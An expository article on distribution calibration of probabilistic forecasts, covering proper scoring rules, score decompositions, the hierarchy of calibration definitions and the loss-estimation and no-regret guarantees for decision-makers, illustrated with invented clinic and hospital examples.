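# Distribution calibration: what it guarantees to decision-makers and how to achieve it

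## Forecasts, losses and calibration

A probabilistic forecaster is distribution calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the same forecast, the outcomes follow the forecast distribution. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the underlying idea to check statements such as "a 30 percent chance of rain", and machine-learning researchers adopted it for classifiers and regression models that output probabilities. It matters most when one party makes the forecasts and another has to act on them.

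*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that trains a model to predict the probability of each of several skin diseases from an image of a lesion, then sells the model to many healthcare providers. The providers can offer different treatments, so their losses from a wrong decision differ, and a single provider's losses change when a new treatment arrives. The company knows none of these losses and trains the model on a standard objective, such as the likelihood of the training data.

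Before relying on the model, each provider wants to know whether taking the forecasts at face value is the best way to use them, and how much loss to expect if it does. A provider may never learn its loss from experience, because a hospital often cannot follow up on its patients to learn the true diagnosis. A test built around one provider's loss function would help that provider only while its losses stayed the same, and would be of little use to the others. All of them could use a guarantee about the forecasts that holds for any loss function. Perfect probabilities for every patient would provide that guarantee, but no real model has them.

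### Acting on a forecast

In this literature, a forecaster is a function that takes an input (the image) and returns a probability distribution over outcomes (the diseases), called the forecast. The decision-maker who uses the forecast has a set of actions and a loss function $\ell(y,a)$, which gives the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible forecast. In the set-up of Zhao and colleagues, the rule depends on the input only through the forecast, and the loss depends only on the outcome and the action. Calibration's guarantees depend heavily on both restrictions.

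The best response to a forecast $F$, also called the Bayes decision, is the action with the lowest expected loss if $F$ is taken as true:

$$\delta_\ell(F) = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim F}[\ell(Y,a)].$$

Take two invented clinics that each choose between treating a lesion and waiting, and reduce the outcome to malignant or benign. Their losses are:

| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A treats | 0 | 1 |
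| Clinic A waits | 9 | 0 |
| Clinic B treats | 0 | 4 |
| Clinic B waits | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the forecast gives a probability of 0.2 that the lesion is malignant. For clinic A, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from treating and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from waiting, so its best response is to treat. For clinic B, whose treatment is harsher, the expected loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from treating and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 from waiting, so its best response is to wait. Clinic A should treat whenever the probability exceeds 0.1, and clinic B whenever it exceeds 0.4.

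Now suppose the forecasts are wrong, and half of the lesions with a forecast of 0.2 are malignant. Clinic A treats them all and loses 0.5 per patient, less than the 0.8 it planned for, and treating was still the right choice. Clinic B waits and loses 3.0 per patient instead of the planned 1.2. It would have lost only 2.0 by treating. The error in the forecasts harms only clinic B, and a trial at clinic A would not have revealed the problem.

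A surprise similar to clinic B's also occurs with real images. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven disease categories, and considered a hospital that chooses between treatment and no treatment. Over random splits of the data, the loss the hospital would incur was generally much greater than the loss it would compute from the forecasts.

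### Calibration of a yes-or-no event

For events that either happen or do not, the definition of calibration is old and uncontroversial. The standard illustration comes from Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent happen in the long run. Write $Y = 1$ if the event happens and $p$ for the forecast probability. Then calibration means

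$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that the forecaster issues. It is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes over many cases. One lesion that turns out malignant after a forecast of 0.2 is no evidence of anything much.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Suppose that one lesion in five is malignant, and that a forecaster ignores the image and always issues 0.2. Every case receives 0.2 and one in five is malignant, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, compares this base-rate forecaster with one that issues the true probability given everything observed. Both are calibrated, but only the second is informative. With only the base rate, clinic A has to treat every patient and clinic B has to treat none.

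Another forecaster does look at the image and sorts the lesions into two groups. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to a third of them, and half of those are malignant. It assigns 0.05 to the rest, and one in twenty of those is malignant. The overall rate is still one in five and this forecaster is also calibrated, but both clinics can treat the first group and leave the second untreated. Clinic A's average loss falls from 0.80 to 0.47, and clinic B's from 1.20 to 0.87.

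The second forecaster's advantage is that its forecasts are sharper, or more concentrated. Sharper forecasts are closer to 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no event, and have narrower intervals for a real-valued outcome such as tomorrow's temperature. Unlike calibration, sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can maximize it for yes-or-no events by issuing only 0s and 1s. Sharpness is therefore useful only when the forecasts are also calibrated. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) adopts the principle, from the forecasting literature, that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

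### Proper scoring rules

To weigh the two properties together, forecasters use a scoring rule, a penalty $S(F,y)$ that depends on the forecast $F$ and the outcome $y$. Write $S(F,G)$ for the expected penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome in fact follows the distribution $G$. The rule is proper if

$$S(G,G) \le S(F,G) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G,$$

so that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality.) In a talk on forecast evaluation, Gneiting motivated the condition with a forecaster who serves a company. The company expects the forecaster's honest best assessment, but can count on getting it only if honesty also minimizes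 the forecaster's expected penalty.

Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. One is the absolute difference between the forecast probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, coded 0 or 1. If the event has a true probability of 0.2, the expected penalty is $0.2(1 - q) + 0.8q = 0.2 + 0.6q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$, so the forecaster does best by forecasting a probability of 0 for an event that happens one time in five. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, which is strictly proper.

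Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability (or, for a real-valued outcome, the density) that the forecast gave to what happened. For the same event, the expected log loss is 0.50 for a forecast of 0.2, 0.59 for a forecast of 0.4 and 0.64 for a forecast of 0.05. Log loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite when the forecast gave the outcome a probability of zero. It is also strictly proper.

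Pinball loss, or the check score, applies to real-valued outcomes and looks at one quantile of the forecast. Let $q_\tau$ be the value below which the forecast puts a probability of $\tau$. Then

$$\rho_\tau(F,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q_\tau) & \text{if } y \ge q_\tau,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q_\tau - y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.9 and a forecast quantile of 10, the penalty is 1.8 for an outcome of 12 and 0.2 for an outcome of 8. Because an outcome above the quantile is penalized nine times as much per unit as one below it, the expected penalty is lowest when the outcome exceeds the quantile one time in ten. The rule is therefore proper, but it is not strictly proper, since two forecasts with the same 0.9-quantile get the same penalty however much they differ elsewhere. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that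 this is typical of rules that first reduce the forecast to a summary. Averaging over many values of τ makes the penalty depend on the rest of the distribution too, and Kuleshov and Deshpande average over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in their regression experiments.

A loss function like the clinics' also produces a scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the loss its user incurs from the best response to it, $S(F,y) = \ell(y, \delta_\ell(F))$. If outcomes follow $G$, the best response to $G$ has the lowest expected loss of any action, including the best response to $F$, so the rule is proper. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses this construction to apply results about scores to decisions. A provider with its own loss function therefore has its own proper scoring rule, though usually not a strictly proper one. For example, Clinic A's rule gives forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 the same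 score for the same outcome, because the clinic treats in both cases.

Every proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A good average log loss reported by the seller is therefore not enough to determine which of two models a particular clinic should buy.

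### Splitting the score in two

Any proper score can be split into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures how well the forecasts distinguish between cases. Foster and Hart trace this result for the Brier score to Sanders (1963). Bröcker (2008) derived it for any strictly proper score and any finite set of outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

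Collect all the cases that receive a given forecast $F$, and let $C$ be the distribution that their outcomes actually follow. The average score in this group is $S(F,C)$. Add and subtract $S(C,C)$, the score the group would have had if the forecast had been $C$, and then average over all the groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(F,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(F,C) - S(C,C)]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[S(C,C)]}_{\text{refinement term}}.$$

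The calibration term is the average extra loss from issuing $F$ when $C$ was right. It is never negative, by the definition of a proper rule, and it is zero if $F$ and $C$ agree. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between forecast and frequency. For log loss, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

The refinement term is the loss that remains after replacing each forecast with the outcome frequencies among the cases that received it. It is low when these groups of cases are nearly pure, with some containing almost only malignant lesions and others almost only benign ones. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the calibration term as the loss that post-processing could remove by relabelling the forecasts in the best possible way, and the refinement term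 as the loss that would remain. Lowering the refinement term requires a model that separates the cases better.

Add to the two earlier forecasters an overconfident one, which sorts the lesions into the same two groups but issues 0.8 to the group in which half are malignant. Their Brier scores split as follows:

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: 0.2 for everyone | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
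| Sorted: 0.5 for a third, 0.05 for the rest | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Overconfident: 0.8 for that third, 0.05 for the rest | 0.030 | 0.115 | 0.145 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better than the base rate even though the base rate is calibrated and the forecaster is not, so a good score does not guarantee calibration. The refinement term equals the score of the base rate (0.160, the "uncertainty") minus the resolution, which is 0.045 here and zero for a forecaster that always issues the same probability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the resulting test of usefulness, which is that the resolution should exceed the calibration term. This forecaster passes, with a resolution of 0.045 and a calibration term of 0.030.

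The literature uses "sharpness" inconsistently. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses it for the refinement term, while Berta and colleagues use it for the resolution. Here it means the concentration of the forecasts, which corresponds to refinement only if the forecaster is calibrated. For example, the overconfident forecaster is sharper than the sorted one but has the same refinement.

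A seller can remove the calibration term for all buyers at once, because issuing $C$ in place of $F$ removes it under every proper rule. Foster and Hart show that this replacement attains the minimum for all proper rules simultaneously. Comparisons of refinement, however, can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, which is also proper.

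When the outcome has only two values, $F$ and $C$ are single numbers, and calibration as Dawid described it means that they are equal. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call this the universal concept of reliability for such outcomes. With seven diseases, a forecast is a list of seven probabilities. Calibration could be required of only the top probability, for example, or of each disease's probability taken alone. Distribution calibration requires the whole list to match the outcome frequencies among the cases that share it, so that $F$ equals $C$ in every entry. The calibration term is then zero under every proper rule, including those derived from the losses of clinic A and clinic B.

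## What each form of calibration conditions on

To check a forecaster's calibration, we collect a group of cases and compare their forecasts with their outcomes. Definitions of calibration differ mainly in how they group the cases, and each definition conditions on whatever the cases in a group have in common. Some definitions pool all the cases. Others group cases that share one number taken from the forecast, such as the probability of the most likely disease. Distribution calibration groups cases that share the whole forecast, and individual calibration groups cases that share the input. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) tabulates what most of the definitions in use condition on.

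In this section, $X$ is the input, $F$ is the forecast for it and $Y$ is the outcome. If the outcome is one of several classes, $f(y)$ is the probability that $F$ assigns to class $y$. If the outcome is a real number, $F(y)$ is the probability that $F$ assigns to an outcome of at most $y$. The forecast varies from case to case, so an expectation such as $\mathbb{E}[F(y)]$ is an average over the population of cases.

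### All cases pooled

Marginal calibration means that the average of all the forecasts equals the overall distribution of outcomes:

$$\Pr(Y \le y) = \mathbb{E}[F(y)] \quad\text{for every } y,$$

or, for classes, $\Pr(Y = y) = \mathbb{E}[f(y)]$. If one lesion in five is malignant, the forecast probabilities of malignancy have to average 0.2, and it makes no difference which patients get the high ones. A seller can achieve this knowing only the class frequencies, without the diagnosis of any particular patient. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call such a classifier "adjusted", and complain that some of the literature calls it calibrated.

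Quantile calibration applies to real-valued outcomes. Let $q_\tau(F)$ be the value below which $F$ puts a probability of $\tau$. Over all cases pooled, the outcome has to fall below this value a fraction $\tau$ of the time:

$$\Pr(Y \le q_\tau(F)) = \tau \quad\text{for every } \tau \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Under quantile calibration, an interval from the 5 percent quantile to the 95 percent quantile contains the outcome in 90 percent of cases. The usual check uses the probability integral transform, $F(Y)$, which is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. For continuous forecasts, quantile calibration holds exactly when $F(Y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

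Both conditions can hold for forecasts that are badly wrong. Imagine a hospital that forecasts how long its patients will stay. Half of them get the forecast "uniform on 0 to 10 days", and in fact their stays are uniform on 0 to 5 days. The other half get "uniform on 10 to 20 days", and their stays are uniform on 15 to 20 days. The share of stays that end before a given quantile of the forecast is:

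| Quantile level | Quantiles of the two forecasts | Patients forecast 0–10 | Patients forecast 10–20 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 and 13 days | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5 and 15 days | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8 and 18 days | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The last column is exact at every level, so the forecaster is quantile calibrated. But the stays are shorter than one forecast predicts and longer than the other predicts, and these errors cancel only when the two forecasts are pooled. The forecaster is not marginally calibrated, because the two forecasts together put half of their probability between 5 and 15 days, and no stay lasts between 5 and 15 days.

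Now suppose the patients with the 0–10 forecast stay 10 to 20 days and those with the 10–20 forecast stay 0 to 10, again uniformly. The average forecast and the pooled stays are both uniform on 0 to 20 days, so marginal calibration holds exactly, even though every patient's stay falls outside their forecast's range. Quantile calibration fails this time, because at every level half of the patients have stays below the forecast quantile.

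Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, showed that a forecaster that is correct for some information set passes both tests. They later conjectured that passing both is not enough for distribution calibration, and Gneiting and Resin proved it with the example below, recast here as hospital stays. Each row is the forecast that a third of the patients receive, and it lists the probabilities of leaving in week one, two or three. Each probability is spread evenly over its week.

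| Forecast | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |

Averaged over the rows, the forecast and actual probabilities are both one third for each week. The forecasts' 0.25-quantiles are 3.5, 7 and 7 days, and 25, 10 and 40 percent of stays fall below them, which averages 25 percent. At every other level, the average share of stays below the quantiles also matches the level, even though all three forecasts are wrong.

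A less contrived failure arises whenever a forecast consists of random draws, as with weather ensembles and generative neural networks. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) point out in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that if the draws come from the true distribution, the forecasts are marginally calibrated, because chance errors in the draws average out across forecasts. Each forecast still contains those errors. With nine draws of a continuous quantity, the forecast gives zero probability to anything below the lowest draw or above the highest, but the outcome falls there one time in five.

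### One number from the forecast

For classifiers, the most popular condition looks only at the class with the highest probability. Write $\hat y$ for that class. Confidence calibration means

$$\Pr(Y = \hat y \mid f(\hat y) = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p,$$

so that among all cases whose top class gets a probability of 0.8, the top class is correct 80 percent of the time. The other classes are unconstrained. In an example from Resin and colleagues, every case gets the forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the classes in fact occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The forecaster is confidence calibrated, although its top class is not the most common one and its probability for the last class is three times too high.

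Class-wise calibration covers every class, one at a time:

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid f(y) = p) = p \quad\text{for every class } y \text{ and every } p.$$

For the seven skin diseases, this means seven separate yes-or-no checks. The melanoma check groups together all patients given a probability of 0.1 for melanoma, even if their probabilities for the other six diseases differ, and requires that one in ten of the group have melanoma.

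It is tempting to think that a list of probabilities must be right if each entry is right in this sense. Resin and colleagues give a counterexample with four classes and four forecasts, each of which goes to a quarter of the cases:

| | Forecast for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 |
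| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |
| D | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |

Class 1 gets a probability of 0.4 only in forecast A, where it occurs 40 percent of the time. It gets 0.2 in forecasts B, C and D, where it occurs 10, 10 and 40 percent of the time, an average of 20 percent. The same holds for the other classes, so the forecaster is class-wise calibrated. It is also confidence calibrated, because the top class in each forecast gets 0.4 and occurs 40 percent of the time. However, none of the four forecasts gives the correct probability for every class.

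The error matters when a decision depends on more than one class. Suppose the classes are diseases and a drug works only against diseases 1 and 3. A doctor who receives forecast A expects the drug to work with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, but it works for 80 percent of patients with that forecast. For patients with forecast B, the doctor expects a probability of 0.4, but the drug works for 20 percent.

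### The whole forecast

Distribution calibration rules out this kind of cancellation, because it only pools cases whose forecasts agree in every entry:

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid F) = f(y) \quad\text{for every class } y,$$

or, for real-valued outcomes, $\Pr(Y \le y \mid F) = F(y)$ for every $y$. This is the condition $C = F$ from the score decomposition. In the hospital, the patients with the 0–10 forecast would need stays that are uniform on 0 to 10 days, and the patients with the 10–20 forecast stays that are uniform on 10 to 20. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* draws the practical conclusion: a user who knows the forecast and nothing else relevant (2024) should use it as it is, without correcting it.

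Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, proved that distribution calibration implies quantile calibration. Their three-step proof assumes that every forecast is continuous, so that $q_\tau(F)$ exists for every level, and fixes a level $\tau$.

1. Among the cases that receive a particular forecast $F$, the quantile $q_\tau(F)$ is a fixed number, because it depends on nothing but $F$.
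2. The outcomes of these cases follow $F$, so the fraction of them that falls below the quantile is $\Pr(Y \le q_\tau(F) \mid F) = F(q_\tau(F)) = \tau$.
3. This fraction is $\tau$ for every forecast, so it is still $\tau$ after averaging over all the forecasts, and $\Pr(Y \le q_\tau(F)) = \tau$.

The converse does not hold, because an average of $\tau$ over all the forecasts does not require each forecast to contribute $\tau$. The first hospital's 30 percent, for example, was the average of 60 percent and 0 percent.

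Averaging also gives the weaker conditions for classes. The cases with $f(y) = p$ are a union of groups that each share a whole forecast, so for a distribution calibrated forecaster

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid f(y) = p) = \mathbb{E}[\Pr(Y = y \mid F) \mid f(y) = p] = \mathbb{E}[f(y) \mid f(y) = p] = p,$$

which is class-wise calibration. Averaging once more, over $p$, gives marginal calibration.

For some other summaries of a forecast, such as its variance or standard deviation, a failed check on pooled cases does not prove miscalibration, because the check can fail even when every forecast is correct. Suppose that both of the hospital's forecasts are now correct and each has a standard deviation of 2.9 days. Pooling all the cases with that forecast standard deviation includes every patient, and the pooled stays, uniform on 0 to 20 days, have a standard deviation of 5.8 days. Gneiting and Resin show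 the same problem with normal distributions, and prove that it cannot happen for means, quantiles or the probability of staying below a threshold. Mixing distributions with the same mean preserves that mean, but mixing distributions with the same standard deviation can produce one with a larger standard deviation.

### The input

Individual calibration requires the forecast to be correct for each input:

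$$\Pr(Y \le y \mid X) = F(y) \quad\text{for every } y.$$

Distribution calibration conditions on the forecast, so it groups cases with the same forecast, even if their inputs are quite different. Readers often think it conditions on the input, and the notation can be confusing. Marx and colleagues write the forecast as $Q_{Y\mid X}$, a distribution of the outcome given the input, and then define distribution calibration as conditional on $Q_{Y\mid X}$. Song and colleagues likewise write that calibration allows optimal decisions "for each individual prediction", where a prediction is a forecast that many patients may share.

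An example from Kull and Flach shows how much the two conditions can differ. It has eight cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The features of a case determine its true probability of "yes", which is 1.0 for two of the cases and 0.5 for the other six. A model gives one score to the two certain cases and two of the others, and a different score to the remaining four. Three of the four cases in the first group turn out "yes", as do two of the four in the second, so the calibrated forecasts are 0.75 and 0.5. The forecast of 0.75 matches the frequency of "yes" in the first group, but no case in that group has a true probability of 0.75.

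Proper scores such as log loss measure this difference. The average log loss is 0.628 for the calibrated forecasts and 0.520 for the true probabilities. Kull and Flach call the gap the grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. It is part of the refinement term of the decomposition, so replacing each forecast value with another cannot remove it.

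*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) separated the two ideas by asking what information the forecaster had. A forecast is "ideal" if it equals the outcome distribution given all the available information. Every ideal forecast is distribution calibrated, but a distribution calibrated forecast may not be ideal, because the forecaster may use only part of its information. For example, the base-rate forecaster ignores the image, so it is distribution calibrated but not individually calibrated.

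Individual calibration implies distribution calibration, because a forecast that matches the outcome distribution for each input also matches it on average over the inputs that share that forecast. The two are equivalent if no two inputs share a forecast, because the forecast then identifies the input. A neural network whose outputs almost never repeat exactly is close to this situation, so practical methods have to use outcomes from cases with similar forecasts. Individual calibration usually can't be achieved, since most inputs occur only once in the data.

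### Which conditions imply which

Resin and colleagues worked out the full set of implications. For unordered classes they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{distribution} &\Rightarrow \text{class-wise} \Rightarrow \text{marginal},\\
\text{distribution} &\Rightarrow \text{class-wise confidence} \Rightarrow \text{confidence},\\
\text{distribution} &\Rightarrow \text{modal}.
\end{aligned}$$

Class-wise confidence calibration conditions on both the top class and its probability. The paper also introduces modal calibration, which requires the top class to be the most common outcome among cases with that top class. The paper gives a counterexample to every other implication between these forms of calibration. In particular, a class-wise calibrated forecaster need not be confidence calibrated, and a confidence calibrated forecaster need not be marginally calibrated.

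For real-valued outcomes, both of the pooled conditions have a stricter version that conditions on one number from the forecast. The first takes the cases that share a $\tau$-quantile and requires the outcome to fall below that quantile a fraction $\tau$ of the time. For continuous forecasts, this implies quantile calibration. The second takes the cases that share a forecast probability of staying below a threshold and requires the outcome to stay below it with that frequency. This implies marginal calibration. Distribution calibration implies both stricter versions, but Resin and colleagues construct six forecasts over three ordered outcomes that satisfy both without being distribution calibrated. A few of the other implications for real-valued outcomes are conjectures.

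Quantile calibration makes sense only when the outcomes have an order. If the three weeks in the earlier example were three diseases numbered arbitrarily, swapping the numbers of the last two would make the forecasts no longer quantile calibrated, because the outcome would fall in the lower half of the forecast 45 percent of the time instead of 50.

Distribution calibration is the strongest condition in these hierarchies because Resin and colleagues adopt Dawid's principle that forecasts should be judged only by the forecasts and the outcomes. Any stronger condition would also have to use the inputs. Distribution calibration is also the hardest to check. Confidence calibration needs one plot of outcome frequencies against forecast probabilities, and class-wise calibration needs one per class. Resin and colleagues consider distribution calibration very hard to check when there are more than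 two classes.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, use a single definition to connect the two ends of the scale. Choose any summary $\Gamma(F)$ of the forecast, collect the cases that share it, and require the average forecast in the group to match the outcomes:

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid \Gamma(F)) = \mathbb{E}[f(y) \mid \Gamma(F)] \quad\text{for every } y.$$

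Conditioning on a summary that is the same for every forecast gives marginal calibration, and conditioning on the forecast itself gives distribution calibration. A finer summary always gives a stronger condition. For example, a system in Wisconsin's public schools predicts whether a pupil will graduate on time and sorts pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. If the summary is the risk category, the average prediction in each category should equal the graduation rate there, but the system's published results do not meet this condition.

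### Why most of the differences vanish for yes-or-no outcomes

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single number $p$, the probability of "yes". Conditioning on that probability is the same as conditioning on the whole forecast, so class-wise and distribution calibration both reduce to Dawid's condition, $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid p) = p$.

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that quantile calibration also reduces to it, which is less obvious because quantile calibration pools all the cases. Because the outcome is discrete, they replace it with a random number, drawn between 0 and $p$ for a "yes" and between $p$ and 1 for a "no". Quantile calibration then means that these numbers, pooled over all cases, are uniform between 0 and 1.

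Suppose the forecaster issues finitely many values of $p$, all strictly between 0 and 1, and consider the cases with one particular value. If "yes" occurs among them with frequency $q$, their numbers have density $q/p$ below $p$ and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ above it. At the point $p$ the density drops by

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

No other forecast has a drop at this point, so nothing can cancel it. The pooled density is flat only if every drop is zero, which means $q = p$ for every forecast. (The full proof also covers forecasters that issue a continuum of values.)

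With three outcomes this protection disappears, because two different forecasts can jump at the same place. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example in which half of the cases get the forecast (1/2, 1/2, 0) and have outcome frequencies (3/4, 1/4, 0). The other half get (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and have frequencies (1/4, 3/8, 3/8). Both forecasts jump at 1/2. The first group's density is 1.5 below that point and 0.5 above it, and the second group's is the reverse, so the errors cancel as the hospital's did and the pooled density is flat.

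Even for yes-or-no outcomes, confidence and marginal calibration are weaker than distribution calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the lesions a 0.8 probability of malignancy and the other half 0.2. If 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second are malignant, the top class is right 90 percent of the time in the first group and 70 percent in the second. The average is 80 percent, which matches the forecaster's confidence, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated even though both of its forecasts are wrong.

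### A short history of the names

Before the idea got its names, the calibration term in Bröcker's 2008 decomposition compared each whole forecast with the outcomes that followed it.

Tsyplakov coined "auto-calibration" three years later, in a comment on a dispute among forecasters about what calibration should mean. One side had proposed "complete calibration", which requires the probability integral transforms of a time series to be uniform and independent. Tsyplakov objected that the notion has nothing essential to do with time series and wrote that "it is about conditioning". The new name refers to the forecast being calibrated with respect to itself. Gneiting and Ranjan adopted the term the same year, in a paper that a journal published in 2013, and it remains the usual term in statistics.

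Machine learning researchers reached the same condition through classifiers. Kull and Flach defined calibrated scores for several classes as the class frequencies given the whole vector of scores, and called this calibration. Both also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Song and colleagues, which extended the principle to regression and named it distribution calibration. That paper presented the concept as new. It was new as a target for recalibrating regression models, but Tsyplakov had already written the same equation for real-valued outcomes.

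The other names are used less consistently, and two of them are easy to misread. "Marginal calibration" has two meanings in a single paper by Marx and colleagues, one for regression and one for classification. Song and colleagues use "quantile calibration" for the pooled condition, while Gneiting and Resin use it for the stricter version that conditions on the forecast quantile.

| Term | Used by | Condition |
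|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Tsyplakov; Gneiting and Ranjan | Distribution calibration |
| Canonical calibration | Marx and colleagues, for classes | Distribution calibration |
| Marginal calibration | Marx and colleagues, for real-valued outcomes | Marginal calibration |
| Marginal calibration | Marx and colleagues, for classes | Class-wise calibration |
| Probabilistic calibration | Gneiting and Ranjan | Quantile calibration |
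| Quantile calibration | Song and colleagues | Quantile calibration |
| Quantile calibration | Gneiting and Resin; Resin and colleagues | The quantile condition among cases that share the forecast quantile |
| Top-label calibration | Marx and colleagues | Confidence calibration |

"Strong calibration" can mean distribution calibration, but Gneiting and Resin report that it is also used for calibration conditional on the inputs. "Threshold calibration" also has two meanings. Gneiting and Resin use it for calibration conditional on the forecast probability that the outcome falls below a threshold. Marx and colleagues use it for quantile calibration within the groups formed by whether that probability exceeds some level.

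This difference can change whether a model passes a test. The first hospital's forecasts are quantile calibrated as Song and colleagues define it, but not as Gneiting and Resin do. Among patients whose forecast has a median of 5 days, every stay ends within 5 days, when only half should.

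## What distribution calibration promises a decision-maker

A decision-maker who acts on distribution-calibrated forecasts gets two guarantees, whatever their loss function. The average loss they compute from the forecasts equals the average loss they incur, and no other rule that uses only the forecast has a lower average loss than the best response. Zhao and colleagues call these guarantees accurate loss estimation and no regret.

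To state them exactly, let $\hat Y$ be an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast $F$, and let $\delta$ be any decision rule. If the forecaster is distribution calibrated, then for every loss function $\ell$ and every rule $\delta$

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(F))] &= \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,\delta(F))] && \text{(accurate loss estimation)},\\
\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,\delta_\ell(F))] &\le \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,\delta(F))] && \text{(no regret)}.
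\end{aligned}$$

A clinic can compute the left-hand side of the first line as soon as it has the forecasts, because $\hat Y$ comes from the forecast, not the patient. The difference between the two sides is the loss-estimation gap. The second line compares the best response with every other use of the forecasts, including rules that correct a forecast before acting on it.

### Why the guarantees hold

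The proof, which Simeone sets out in similar form, looks at one forecast at a time and then averages.

1. Take all the cases that receive a particular forecast $F$. The rule sees only the forecast, so it takes the same action $a$ in all of them.
2. The outcomes of these cases follow $F$, so their average loss is $\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}[\ell(Y,a)]$. This is also the loss that the decision-maker computes from $F$.
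3. Averaging over all the forecasts gives accurate loss estimation.
4. The best response has the lowest computed loss for $F$ by definition. Step 2 holds for every action, so the best response also has the lowest incurred loss among these cases. Averaging over all the forecasts gives no regret.

When clinic A uses the sorted forecaster, it treats the third of the lesions that have a forecast of 0.5 and expects to lose 0.5 on each. Half of them are benign, and the clinic loses 1 for each benign lesion it treats, so it does lose 0.5 on average. It leaves the other lesions untreated and expects to lose 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 on each, which is also its actual average loss on them. Across all lesions, its expected and actual average losses are both 0.47.

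The argument works for each forecast separately, so the guarantees also hold within any group of cases selected by forecast. For example, a clinic that sees only patients with a forecast above 0.3 can still rely on the loss it computes for them.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain the same fact without mentioning losses. If a forecaster is calibrated, replacing each real outcome with one drawn from its forecast leaves the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes unchanged. The loss from a forecast-based rule depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so its average doesn't change either. Their survey covers yes-or-no outcomes, but the same argument applies to any number of classes.

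### Knowing the loss in advance

Zhao and colleagues consider loss estimation important because, in most prediction tasks, outcomes arrive late or never. A hospital with calibrated forecasts can still estimate the loss from its decisions and evaluate the model on patients without a diagnosis.

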